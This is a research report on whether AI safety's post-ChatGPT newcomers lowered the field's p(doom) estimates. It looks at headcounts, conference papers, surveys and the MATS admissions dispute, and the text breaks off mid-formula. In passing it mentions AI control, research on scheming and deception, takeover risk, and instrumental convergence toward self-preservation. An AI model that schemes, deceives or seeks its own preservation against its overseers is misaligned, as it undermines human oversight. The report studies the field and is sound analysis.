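# Did newcomers after ChatGPT change the AI safety field's estimates of catastrophe?

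## What is claimed about newcomers and p(doom)

People in AI safety do research and policy work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some study the faults of systems already in use. Others worry mainly about future systems that would outperform people at almost everything and might kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. The field grew out of this worry about future systems, though for a long time few people outside it shared or took seriously that concern. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the field received more money and attention and expanded quickly.

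A common claim is that the field became less alarmed as it grew because newcomers joined for different reasons. On this account, early members joined because they thought AI might well end in catastrophe, since there was hardly any other reason to join, while many later members came for a job, a research topic or a policy role. If this is right, a fall in the field's average estimate is evidence about who joined the field more than about the risk from AI.

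### What p(doom) measures

In AI safety, p(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparably bad permanent outcome. It is a degree of belief, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Published values cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, at effectively zero.

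Some of that gap is real disagreement, but people asked for their p(doom) are often answering different questions. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) points out that some people mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, while others allow a century or two. Some give a probability conditional on someone building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Someone who sees a 40% chance of AGI in the next twenty years, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, could honestly report either the conditional 50% or the overall 20%. King also separates the number people reach by their own reasoning from the one they settle on after allowing for everyone else's views. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, put the first above 50% and the second at 10–20%.

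People also differ on which outcomes count as doom. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses four broad ways to define the term, only one of which is human extinction. Broader definitions include any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Quick polls on AGI doom* describes a case in which AI takes power away from humans and human welfare rises rapidly. Many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the distant future) would call that an existential catastrophe, while many other people would consider it a good outcome.

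A comment under King's essay illustrates this with a short dialogue. Alice puts her p(doom) at 90%, counting humans losing control as doom, while Bob puts his at 5% because he counts only humans being killed. Bob also thinks a loss of control is 95% likely, but accepts it as a downside of building AI. Their estimates differ by 85 points even though they expect much the same future.

Even a careful person can give several figures for p(doom). Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential lost. His guess was that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. In 2023 he published estimates of 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful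 AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in that time. A survey could record any of these as his p(doom), depending on its wording. So a difference between the results of two surveys with different questions is weak evidence that anyone's view changed.

A single average also hides disagreement. Suppose ten people all say 20%, while in another group of ten, eight say 1% and two say 96%. Both groups have a mean of 20%, but the median, or middle answer, is 20% in the first group and 1% in the second. It therefore helps to look at the mean, the median, the spread, and the share of people above 50%, who think catastrophe is more likely than not.

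These measures also change by different amounts when new people arrive. Suppose a field of ten gives the answers 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 90 and 90%. The mean is 43%, the median is 35%, and four in ten are above 50%. Now ten newcomers join, all at 5%. The mean drops to 24%, the median drops to 5%, and the share above 50% falls from four in ten to two in ten. The original ten are all still in the field, and none of them has changed their mind. The claim about newcomers describes this kind of shift, which is called a composition effect.

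### How the field opened

The older field was tiny and rather odd by academic standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit his writing with their decision to join. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject into academic philosophy in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. A commenter who was around in 2015 guesses that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI. Most academics dismissed them. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who worried about extinction from early on, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the subject was taboo among AI researchers, who feared for their careers if they raised it. If Krueger is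 right, people who thought the risk from AI was small had little reason to endanger their careers by joining.

Joining the AI safety field became easier after ChatGPT. In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, joined hundreds of other researchers in signing a one-sentence statement initiated by Krueger that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models that year, and the European Union's AI Office followed in 2024. The companies already had safety teams, and Scott Alexander had pointed out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that two of the biggest were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two leading developers of the time. But now OpenAI was also openly recruiting outsiders. In December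 2023 its *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million to academics, nonprofits and students, including a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, and OpenAI wrote in the announcement that "No prior experience working on alignment is required".

Governments also began to fund newcomers. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025 with over £15 million. It has since put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and named a first group of 60 grantees. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time posts in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025.

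The AI safety field's rapid growth began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Understanding AI alignment research*, a June 2022 study of the field's literature, already describes it, and McAleese dates the start of a steep rise in the number of technical organisations to around 2020. This report still uses the end of 2022 as its dividing line, because the claim is about people who arrived after ChatGPT. An entry cohort here means the people who began AI safety work in the same period, before or after that line.

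### Who counts as a member

Whether the AI safety field's estimates of catastrophe fell depends on who counts as part of the field. The core field consists of people employed or funded by organisations dedicated to AI safety or by the safety teams of AI laboratories. The wider field also includes everyone else who publishes or works on AI safety at a university, a company or a government.

Adversarial robustness is the study of how to keep an AI system working when someone feeds it inputs designed to fool it. McAleese counts it as technical AI safety, so a professor who has published one paper on it belongs to the wider field. If no safety organisation funds the work, the professor is outside the core. Readers can infer almost nothing about the professor's p(doom) from the paper, because the problem is worth solving even if AI never threatens anyone's survival.

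An engineer who moves from a lab's product group to its safety team joins the core field that day, even if the move was a manager's idea. Engineers who occasionally help the safety team are harder to classify. McAleese counts only teams that work on safety full time, and concedes that this could leave out many part-timers.

A civil servant who tests AI models is in the core if they work at the British institute, which exists for this purpose, and in the wider field if they work at a regulator with a dozen other duties. Either job is weak evidence of motive. Krueger spent six months helping to set up the British institute, and Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

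Distinguishing the wider field from the core field matters because their estimates of catastrophe could move in opposite directions, or one could change without the other. If a thousand professors who study robustness joined the wider field, its median estimate would fall and the core field's would stay the same.

### Four premises

The claim is really a chain of four:

1. The field's membership changed greatly after 2022.
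2. Many of the entrants lacked prior conviction.
3. Entry therefore selected less strongly on belief than it used to.
4. The field's p(doom) distribution moved down as a result, and surveys show it.

Prior conviction here means believing, before joining the field, that AI poses a serious existential risk, strongly enough for that belief to be a main reason for joining. Someone who puts the risk at 15% but joins because the job is interesting lacks prior conviction, but their estimate still counts toward the average.

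Each premise can be true while the next one is false. Most of a field's members can be replaced without any change in why people join. ChatGPT frightened some people, and if the field had tripled in size by taking in only them, premise 1 would be true and premise 2 false. Krueger's memoir *Diary of a Doomer* describes both frightened and unfrightened people entering the field before ChatGPT. In his account, most of the AI researchers who took up alignment when large language models made it commercially useful, around 2020, were not seriously engaged with existential risk. But from 2021, professors at least as senior as Krueger began to approach him because they feared extinction. The memoir can't establish which group was larger, because it is one man's recollection and frightened colleagues had an obvious reason to seek him out.

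Selection on belief means that people with higher risk estimates are more likely to enter the field or be admitted to it. The suspicion that this happens is familiar. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum discussion of forecasters who put the risk low, one commenter says that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts, and another replies that such selection works in both directions. Even if many newcomers lacked prior conviction, Premise 3 holds only if the earlier cohort had more, and some early members may have come out of curiosity or for a good job at DeepMind. A programme with many applicants per place could also still favour those who take existential risk seriously, however mixed the applicants are.

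Even a much weaker filter would not necessarily lower the field's estimates. The people the field recruits from may have become more worried, so that a machine learning researcher picked at random in 2024 would give a higher estimate than one picked in 2019. Newcomers may also join unworried and become alarmed as they work in the field, and existing members may raise their estimates as AI systems improve. Any of these changes could cancel or outweigh the effect of recruitment.

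The last premise would also fail if the distribution moved but the surveys missed it. Who answers matters as much as how the question is worded. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with safety researchers, warns that everyone approached was already at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. A survey that finds its respondents in the same way will miss many of the newcomers whom the claim is about.

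Even a measured fall in the field's average p(doom) would not prove that newcomers caused it. Existing members might have become more hopeful, for instance because alignment turned out easier than they had feared, and the average would then drop even if every newcomer were as worried as the founders. A breakdown of p(doom) by year of entry would help distinguish the two explanations, but no survey found so far publishes one.

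## How large the field became and who makes it up

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety. The most detailed public estimate is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, for which Stephen McAleese listed every safety organisation he could find and guessed how many full-time posts each had. He put the field at about 600 technical posts and 500 non-technical ones (policy, governance and advocacy) in 2025, up from about 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimate.

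If all 400 people from 2022 were still in the field in 2025, newcomers would hold 700 of its 1,100 posts, or 64%. If a quarter of those 400 had left, newcomers would hold 800 posts, or 73%. Non-technical work grew faster than technical work, from 25% of posts to about 45%.

Some people certainly left their jobs. Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, as saying that only about 16 of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained. But people who leave OpenAI may stay in the field. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which McAleese's tables list with five posts. So it is hard to say how far above 64% the true share should be, and there are also reasons to think that 64% is too high.

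### How reliable the counts are

For each organisation, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. The full-time teams he counted at AI companies include interpretability teams, which study what happens inside a neural network.

People who knew the organisations said some of McAleese's counts were too low and others too high. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, while McAleese lists 30. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical posts there, compared with 10 in the table, and added that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese lists 25 posts at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically about governing very powerful AI. The rest covers AI ethics and the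 humanities more broadly.

For premise 1, the bigger worry is the 2022 figure, because McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but his 2025 data put that number above 100. A commenter suggested that each new count adds people who had already been in the field for years, and that if this pattern holds, the 2025 count is also 50–100% too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his model. He had previously modelled each organisation as growing steadily from one person. He now uses its present size for every year since its founding, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010.

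If the 2022 count missed people who were already working in the field, some of the 700 "new" posts are not new. McAleese's 2025 data allow two rough checks. One is to project the 2025 totals back to 2022 at the growth rates he fitted, 21% a year for technical posts and 30% for non-technical ones. The other is to add up his current figures for every organisation that existed in 2022.

| Basis for the 2022 figure | Posts in 2022 | Non-technical share in 2022 | New posts by 2025, if nobody left |
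|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count at the time | 400 | 25% | 64% |
| 2025 totals run back at the fitted growth rates | about 570 | 40% | about 48% |
| 2025 size of all organisations that existed in 2022 | about 680 | 43% | about 38% |

The last row almost certainly understates growth, because many of those organisations have expanded since 2022. The middle row probably does too, since McAleese fitted his growth rates to data with the same inflated early years. Growth also looks too small because the 2022 count included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, while the 2025 tables include hardly any. The figures suggest that newcomers held roughly half to two-thirds of the posts by 2025, before allowing for departures.

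The evidence for a shift towards policy work is weaker, because the shift is large in the first row but almost absent in the other two. Google Scholar profiles also suggest growth, with 45 researchers listing AI governance as an interest in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. But anyone can add that label to their profile, so some of the increase may come from academics who had already studied technology policy for years.

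Trainees could also add substantially to the total. According to an estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, about twice the number of posts McAleese counted. If a typical fellowship lasts three months, these fellows would do as much work as another 500 to 625 full-time staff, and nearly all of them would be new to the field.

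### Teams at AI companies

McAleese's figure for OpenAI is 25 jobs, 15 technical and 10 in governance. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) takes its figure from testimony in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman by Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee. Kolter's list of safety groups included the alignment team, the people who build guardrails, the people who write the rules for how models should behave, and teams that carry out investigations.

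Both figures could be right, because they seem to count different people. An engineer who stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice works on safety in the ordinary sense, so Kolter's figure probably includes them. McAleese's figure probably leaves them out, because it is based partly on the companies' research agendas and publications. Almost any company with a chatbot would want such an engineer, even if its managers thought the risk of extinction was zero.

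The same difficulty affects a count across several companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), gives a tally of about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, but does not define a safety role. McAleese counts 105 posts at the first three companies and none at xAI. Replacing his 105 with the 373 would raise the whole field from 1,100 posts to nearly 1,400. It would be a mistake to call the extra 268 newcomers, because companies had people working on content rules and misuse before ChatGPT, and a fair comparison would add them to the 2022 figure too.

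DeepMind offers a better comparison, because its safety researchers counted their members the same way each time. In August 2024 they reported that their teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. That is about 90% in total, so even if nobody left, about 47% of the members had arrived in under two years. The researchers said that any total between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on whom one includes, so the growth rate is more informative here than the total. It fits the estimate that about half the core field is new.

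Since then, it has become harder to say who at DeepMind counts as part of the field. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their existential risk team did much of the work on severe risks from Google's most advanced models in 2024, but that by 2026 this work involved "a huge number of teams across Google". Counting only the original team leaves out the people on those other teams, while counting everyone involved would include many whose main job is something else.

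Reorganisations can also change a headcount without anyone joining or leaving. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a single leader in July 2026. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and handed its duties to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but agreed that those staff now hold its responsibilities, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Someone counting by team name could record the loss of a whole safety team while the same people kept doing much the same work.

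### Government institutes

Governments are the clearest case of growth after 2022, because their main institutes did not exist before then. McAleese's figures are 75 posts at the British institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American institute. Those 135 posts make up about a fifth of the growth in his total for the field, which rises by 700 between 2022 and 2025.

The British figure may be low. UK AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, and a budget of £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole staff at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The American institute is smaller, with a budget of about $10 million for the year. The newspaper also says that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan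 and Singapore have similar institutes, most of which are missing from McAleese's tables.

Not everyone at a new institute is new to AI safety. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The 64% calculation already allows for such moves, since it assumes that all 400 people from 2022 are still in the field.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

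The wider field has grown far more than the core. A project published in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

| Year | Safety papers | Safety share of acceptances | All accepted papers |
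|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The growth of the conferences themselves explains little of the increase. If safety had kept its 2022 share of conference papers, there would have been about 115 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, roughly when one would expect research begun after ChatGPT to reach the conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the whole period, 95% appeared in 2023 or later.

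Most of this growth came from outside the established safety organisations. The project searched the author affiliations and acknowledgments in the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to at least one of these groups. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the project could retrieve had one, or 16%.

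The fall in the share of papers tied to safety organisations does not depend on 2019, which had too few papers (nine) to be informative. About a third of all safety papers before 2026 had such a tie, twice the 2026 share. The project estimates that its search misses around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The share fell because safety organisations' output grew from 5 papers to 150 while everyone else's grew from 4 to about 800.

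These figures have weaknesses that matter for premise 1. The line between safety and neighbouring topics such as reliability is fuzzy, and the model is given only the abstract, so its classifications depend on how the abstract is worded. If researchers started describing their usual work as safety once the word became fashionable, the count would rise even though their work had not changed. The project publishes the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look for such cases, but it does not estimate how many there are.

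The conferences are also a poor guide to the older field, because much of its work comes out as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which the project does not count. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to, and only 34 are about scheming and deception. By comparison, 657 are about interpretability, 457 about methods of alignment training and 298 about adversarial robustness. Work on these three topics can bear on existential risk, but it also helps make ordinary products work. The project did not try to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, because language models judge this badly and people disagree about it.

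Twenty times as many papers need not mean twenty times as many people, because several authors usually share one paper and a productive author may have five in a year. More importantly, someone can write a safety paper without joining the field in the sense relevant to the claim about newcomers. A doctoral student might publish one paper on interpretability, because the supervisor had a grant or the problem was fun, and then go to work on advertising systems. A count of papers includes that student, but a count of posts does not, and a survey of safety researchers might or might not reach them.

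### What the boundary changes

By either definition, the field's membership changed greatly after 2022, so premise 1 holds. Newcomers make up perhaps half to two-thirds of the core, and more if many early members left. They are probably a much larger majority of the wider field, though their exact share cannot be determined from papers.

The share of newcomers affects the average estimate. If early members put the chance of catastrophe at 30% on average and newcomers at 10%, a core that is half new would average 20%. A wider field that is 95% new would average 11%, close to the newcomers' own average. A survey that mixes the two groups could produce any average in between, depending on whom it invited.

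## Why people joined after 2022

According to Premise 2, many newcomers lacked prior conviction, so fear of an existential catastrophe was not a main reason they joined. Headcounts can't be used to test this because they don't distinguish engineers who joined out of fear from those who joined for the salary.

### Four motives

Some people joined the field because they thought AI might cause an existential catastrophe and wanted to help prevent it. Others wanted a career with good pay and an employer whose name helps on a CV. Some enjoyed the research problems, such as working out what happens inside a neural network. Others felt a duty, much as an official might about aviation safety, because they thought someone had to govern the technology well and they were in a position to help.

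Most people have more than one of these motives. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes several career histories with mixed motives. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, got a copy of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and later studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. But he still worried about money and a stable career, and says that personal grants left him with no excuse not to do the work. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague" as a student. During a year of internships, he came to feel that something big was happening and that he had realistic job options. He then took a job at Anthropic and found that interpretability suited him.

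Both men started before ChatGPT, so mixed motives are not peculiar to newcomers.

A person's motive for joining is also different from their estimate of catastrophe. Someone who joined for an interesting job may still think catastrophe fairly likely, while a committed campaigner might think a 5% chance of everyone dying is reason enough to change careers. If people who joined for a job gave the same estimates on average as people who joined out of fear, premise 2 could be true without changing the field's p(doom). Conviction and high estimates are probably correlated to some extent, but the evidence on motives doesn't show how strongly.

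### Academics who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known newcomers who were worried about AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more, and no longer thought so. That July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he and many other leading researchers had revised their estimates of the time until human-level AI from decades or even centuries to perhaps a few years or decades. He has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI.

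Both had prior conviction, in the sense that they became afraid before they began the new work. A career motive doesn't explain their change well, because they were already among the most honoured people in computer science, and admitting the danger meant admitting that they had helped to create it. Bengio told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that he probably hadn't wanted to think about it much before, since it is hard to accept that decades of your own work might threaten humanity.

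Newcomers like these would raise the field's average estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but two famous men are weak evidence about the hundreds of people who joined at the same time. Journalists covered their change of view because they were famous, and rarely report on professors who add a safety project to a grant application.

A professor may have ordinary reasons to do that. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no shortage of students. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained half-jokingly that language researchers were moving into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. A supervisor may take up the subject because frightened students ask for it, and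 then write papers with them without sharing their conviction.

Transformer also quotes a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, in which the critics grant that most AI safety researchers are "motivated by genuine concern". The critics thought this concern led researchers to read too much into their results, so they weren't saying it to flatter them. But they meant concern about AI's effects on society, which is broader than fear of extinction. They were also mainly criticizing a small, close-knit group of authors, among whom one would expect conviction to be common.

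### What surveys and interviews found

No representative survey found so far covers why people joined the field after 2022. The closest large survey is from 2023, when Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents included employees of AI companies and policy organisations.

| Influence | Share naming it in their top four |
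|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |

These are all places where people hear arguments about existential risk, so the answers are consistent with many people in the field being convinced by those arguments. They don't prove it, because a student might go to a university group for the arguments, the friends or the job leads. Coefficient Giving also recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of outreach. Most importantly, the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, so they describe people who were in the field before the newcomers arrived.

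According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, many more people entered the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, before 2023. People now more commonly come across AI safety directly. Effective altruists typically hear a moral case for preventing extinction before they see a job advert, but someone who meets the subject in a machine learning course may not. This shift supports premise 2 a little, but the evidence for it is one grantmaker's impression, and the people who came directly include some who were alarmed by ChatGPT.

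Interviews give a more hopeful picture of the newcomers' motives. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals from fields such as law, government, healthcare and technology who were trying to enter AI safety. The professionals described concern about existential and catastrophic risk, a wish to use their experience on problems that matter, and a sense of responsibility, which for some had grown with parenthood or seniority. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs despite having families to support, which suggests they weren't doing it just to improve their CVs.

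Five interviewees also attributed the influx to cuts and upheaval in government, nonprofits and big tech. These had put many experienced people on the job market, some of whom wanted work with a mission. The sample favours committed people, since most interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about recruitment into AI safety. Job seekers also have good reason to sound devoted to the field.

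There is less evidence about people who already work at AI companies. Coefficient Giving surveyed some of them, but its published table does not separate them from the other respondents. Pay is an obvious attraction. Transformer reports that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. That explains why a student would leave a university for a company, but not why they would choose the safety team over a product team, unless product jobs are harder to get or less interesting.

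There is even less evidence about why policy staff joined. One former participant in MATS, the mentoring programme, planned to stay in AI policy in the US government because they thought good policy could matter enormously for developing AI safely. That sounds like both conviction and policy duty. Nobody seems to have surveyed the staff of the new government institutes about why they joined.

Motives can also change after people arrive. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, surveyed the 26 people who completed it in June 2026, many of them academics changing career. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and eighteen said their career goals had shifted at least partly. A high confidence score could reflect any of the four motives, but the shift in goals means that someone's reason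 for staying may differ from their reason for applying.

### The dispute over MATS

The most direct evidence about newcomers' beliefs comes from an argument in the comments under a blog post. In late 2025, *AI safety undervalues founders*, by Ryan Kidd, then co-executive director of MATS, argued that the field should grow faster. Kidd mentioned in the comments that the bar for admission had risen with every programme for four years. This astonished Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, because he thought the typical participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a programme, half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all", and their eyes glazed over when he talked about strategy. He allowed that they might be better machine learning researchers.

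Kidd replied that, in his experience, the claim about half of the participants was incorrect, and he pointed to a falling acceptance rate and to rising mentor ratings and coding scores. He conceded that the average participant spent much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier, but he considered this a good thing. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, and participants had shown much less interest in them than in the seminars.

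Kidd told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that MATS aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but that this is very hard to evaluate day to day. The programme therefore looks at things like job placements, coding tests and citations. Kidd's figures don't establish what participants believe, because someone can score highly on a coding test without having any view on extinction.

A third account came from Simon Lermen, who attended two cohorts, 4.0 in summer 2023 and 8.0 in summer 2025. Lermen called Habryka's charge "sadly somewhat true". He had met people in 8.0 who showed no particular concern about existential risk and seemed never to have thought about it. However, he thought most people in that cohort were very concerned. People with really strong beliefs about AI and extinction were the exception in both cohorts. In a poll he ran during 8.0, a "significant minority" seemed to have pre-ordered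 a forthcoming book by Yudkowsky, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

All of this is testimony, and each person has a stake or a limited view. Kidd was defending his own programme. Habryka objects to much of the field's growth, and he was judging participants partly as potential hires for an organisation with a strong mission. Lermen has no obvious reason to favour either side, but he spoke to only some of his fellow participants and gave no count from his poll. Pre-ordering a book is also a demanding test, since many people don't buy books about what frightens them.

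Habryka was talking about whether people could explain the risk and Lermen about whether they were worried, so their accounts conflict less than they appear to. Field found a similar gap among AI experts in general. In that survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. So half of a MATS cohort could be bad at explaining the danger even if most of the cohort feared it.

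Still, the least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with such ideas. Someone who can't explain the existential risk after three months in a safety programme probably didn't join because of it. If Habryka was even half right, a substantial share of recent participants weren't convinced of the risk when they joined.

It is harder to say whether that share has grown. Both of Lermen's cohorts began after ChatGPT, so his comparison leaves out the older field. He saw no obvious fall in the number of strong believers over the two years it covers. Another commenter said the early cohorts attracted people who had been interested in AI safety for years and wanted something like a summer internship. According to the commenter, such people became rarer as cohorts grew because most of them had already taken part. This could have happened even if MATS was still looking for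 the same things in applicants.

MATS has appealed to more than one motive in its recruiting. MATS (2026) told applicants for its summer programme that reducing risks from unaligned AI was among the world's most urgent problems. On its website at the time of the dispute, MATS invited visitors to launch a career in AI alignment and security. Lermen suggested that MATS should state outright that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who wanted the programme on their CV to help them get a doctoral place or a well-paid job at a lab.

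Two surveys of former participants come up in discussions of why people joined, but neither included a direct question about it. In the 2025 survey by MATS, with 123 respondents, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS asked how the programme had helped, so the 30 who cited their résumé did not necessarily join to advance their careers. None of the main answers was about the mission, so someone who came to prevent extinction would also have picked an answer such as skills or connections. Respondents chose whether to take part, which favours engaged and successful alumni.

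An earlier survey by MATS came closer to measuring motive. In 2024, 72 former participants from the first four programmes answered it, and 30% said they would have come without any stipend. The stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Money evidently wasn't decisive for them, though ambitious people in many industries take unpaid internships to advance their careers. Three of the four programmes began before or just after ChatGPT's release, so most of this evidence concerns the older cohort.

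The evidence supports a modest version of premise 2. Many people have joined since 2022 without strong prior conviction, even through a programme that exists to reduce catastrophic risk. They are probably more common in the wider field, where most people who write safety papers have no visible tie to a safety organisation. But we have no good evidence that they are a majority of newcomers to the core, and Lermen's account suggests that most people in at least one recent cohort were worried.

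### Does safety work need conviction?

The dispute continued over whether people's motives for joining matter. Habryka wrote that he felt "very doomy" about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk, because of the incentives they face. The best-paid and most prestigious jobs for machine learning researchers are at the companies that build the most powerful models, so people without strong views about the danger will tend to move towards those jobs. A training programme can't control what people do after they leave, so on this view, choosing them for their motives is the best way to influence it.

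Others disagreed that belief was necessary. One argued that a person can build good software tools for alignment research without thinking that AI might kill anyone, and that pride in the work or curiosity can motivate people as well as fear can. The same commenter said the field's senior researchers already had more good ideas than they could carry out, so it mainly needed people who could run difficult experiments. Someone replied that building more powerful AI satisfies pride and curiosity at least as well as building alignment tools does. Another participant said the backlog of ideas was nothing new, and that the field still needed people who could judge which ideas were worth pursuing.

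In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a MATS mentor said he wanted researchers who were driven to understand very deeply how intelligence works, and thought that caring about existential risk was only sometimes a good sign of this. Habryka partly conceded the point. He would still want to hire people who shared his organisation's mission, but he felt much less strongly about this for the field as a whole, and could imagine being excited about a programme built around that kind of curiosity.

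One commenter who had helped MIRI with recruitment from 2018 to 2020 said their clearest effect was on a workshop participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left saying they would work on it. A few months later, the participant quit their job to help OpenAI make its models more capable. The story supports Habryka's worry about where people end up, but it also casts some doubt on his remedy, because this recruit appeared to have been persuaded.

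Kidd answered that, by his estimate, only about 2% of MATS alumni work on making AI more capable at the leading companies, while 22% do safety work at for-profit companies. The 2% figure might suggest that few participants came only for the most lucrative job available, but safety jobs at AI companies also pay well, so many participants may still have been career-minded. The 22% figure would not reassure critics who think that safety teams mainly make their employers look responsible.

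People's reasons for joining may depend on the job. Kidd has argued elsewhere that many operations roles, such as finance, legal work and marketing, don't require deep commitment to the mission, while leaders and people who work independently benefit greatly from it. An accountant gets clear instructions and an annual audit, but a researcher who chooses their own projects can spend years on an easy problem that doesn't matter and may never find out. An organisation that hires this way will employ some people whose p(doom) could be almost anything, and all of them count as members of the core field.

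## How entry selects for high risk estimates, and whether it still does

Premise 3 depends on whether people with high estimates were more likely than others to end up in the field, and whether this tendency has weakened since 2022. The motives of newcomers don't settle the premise.

### A simple rule for joining

Suppose that a person joins the field if

p + b > k

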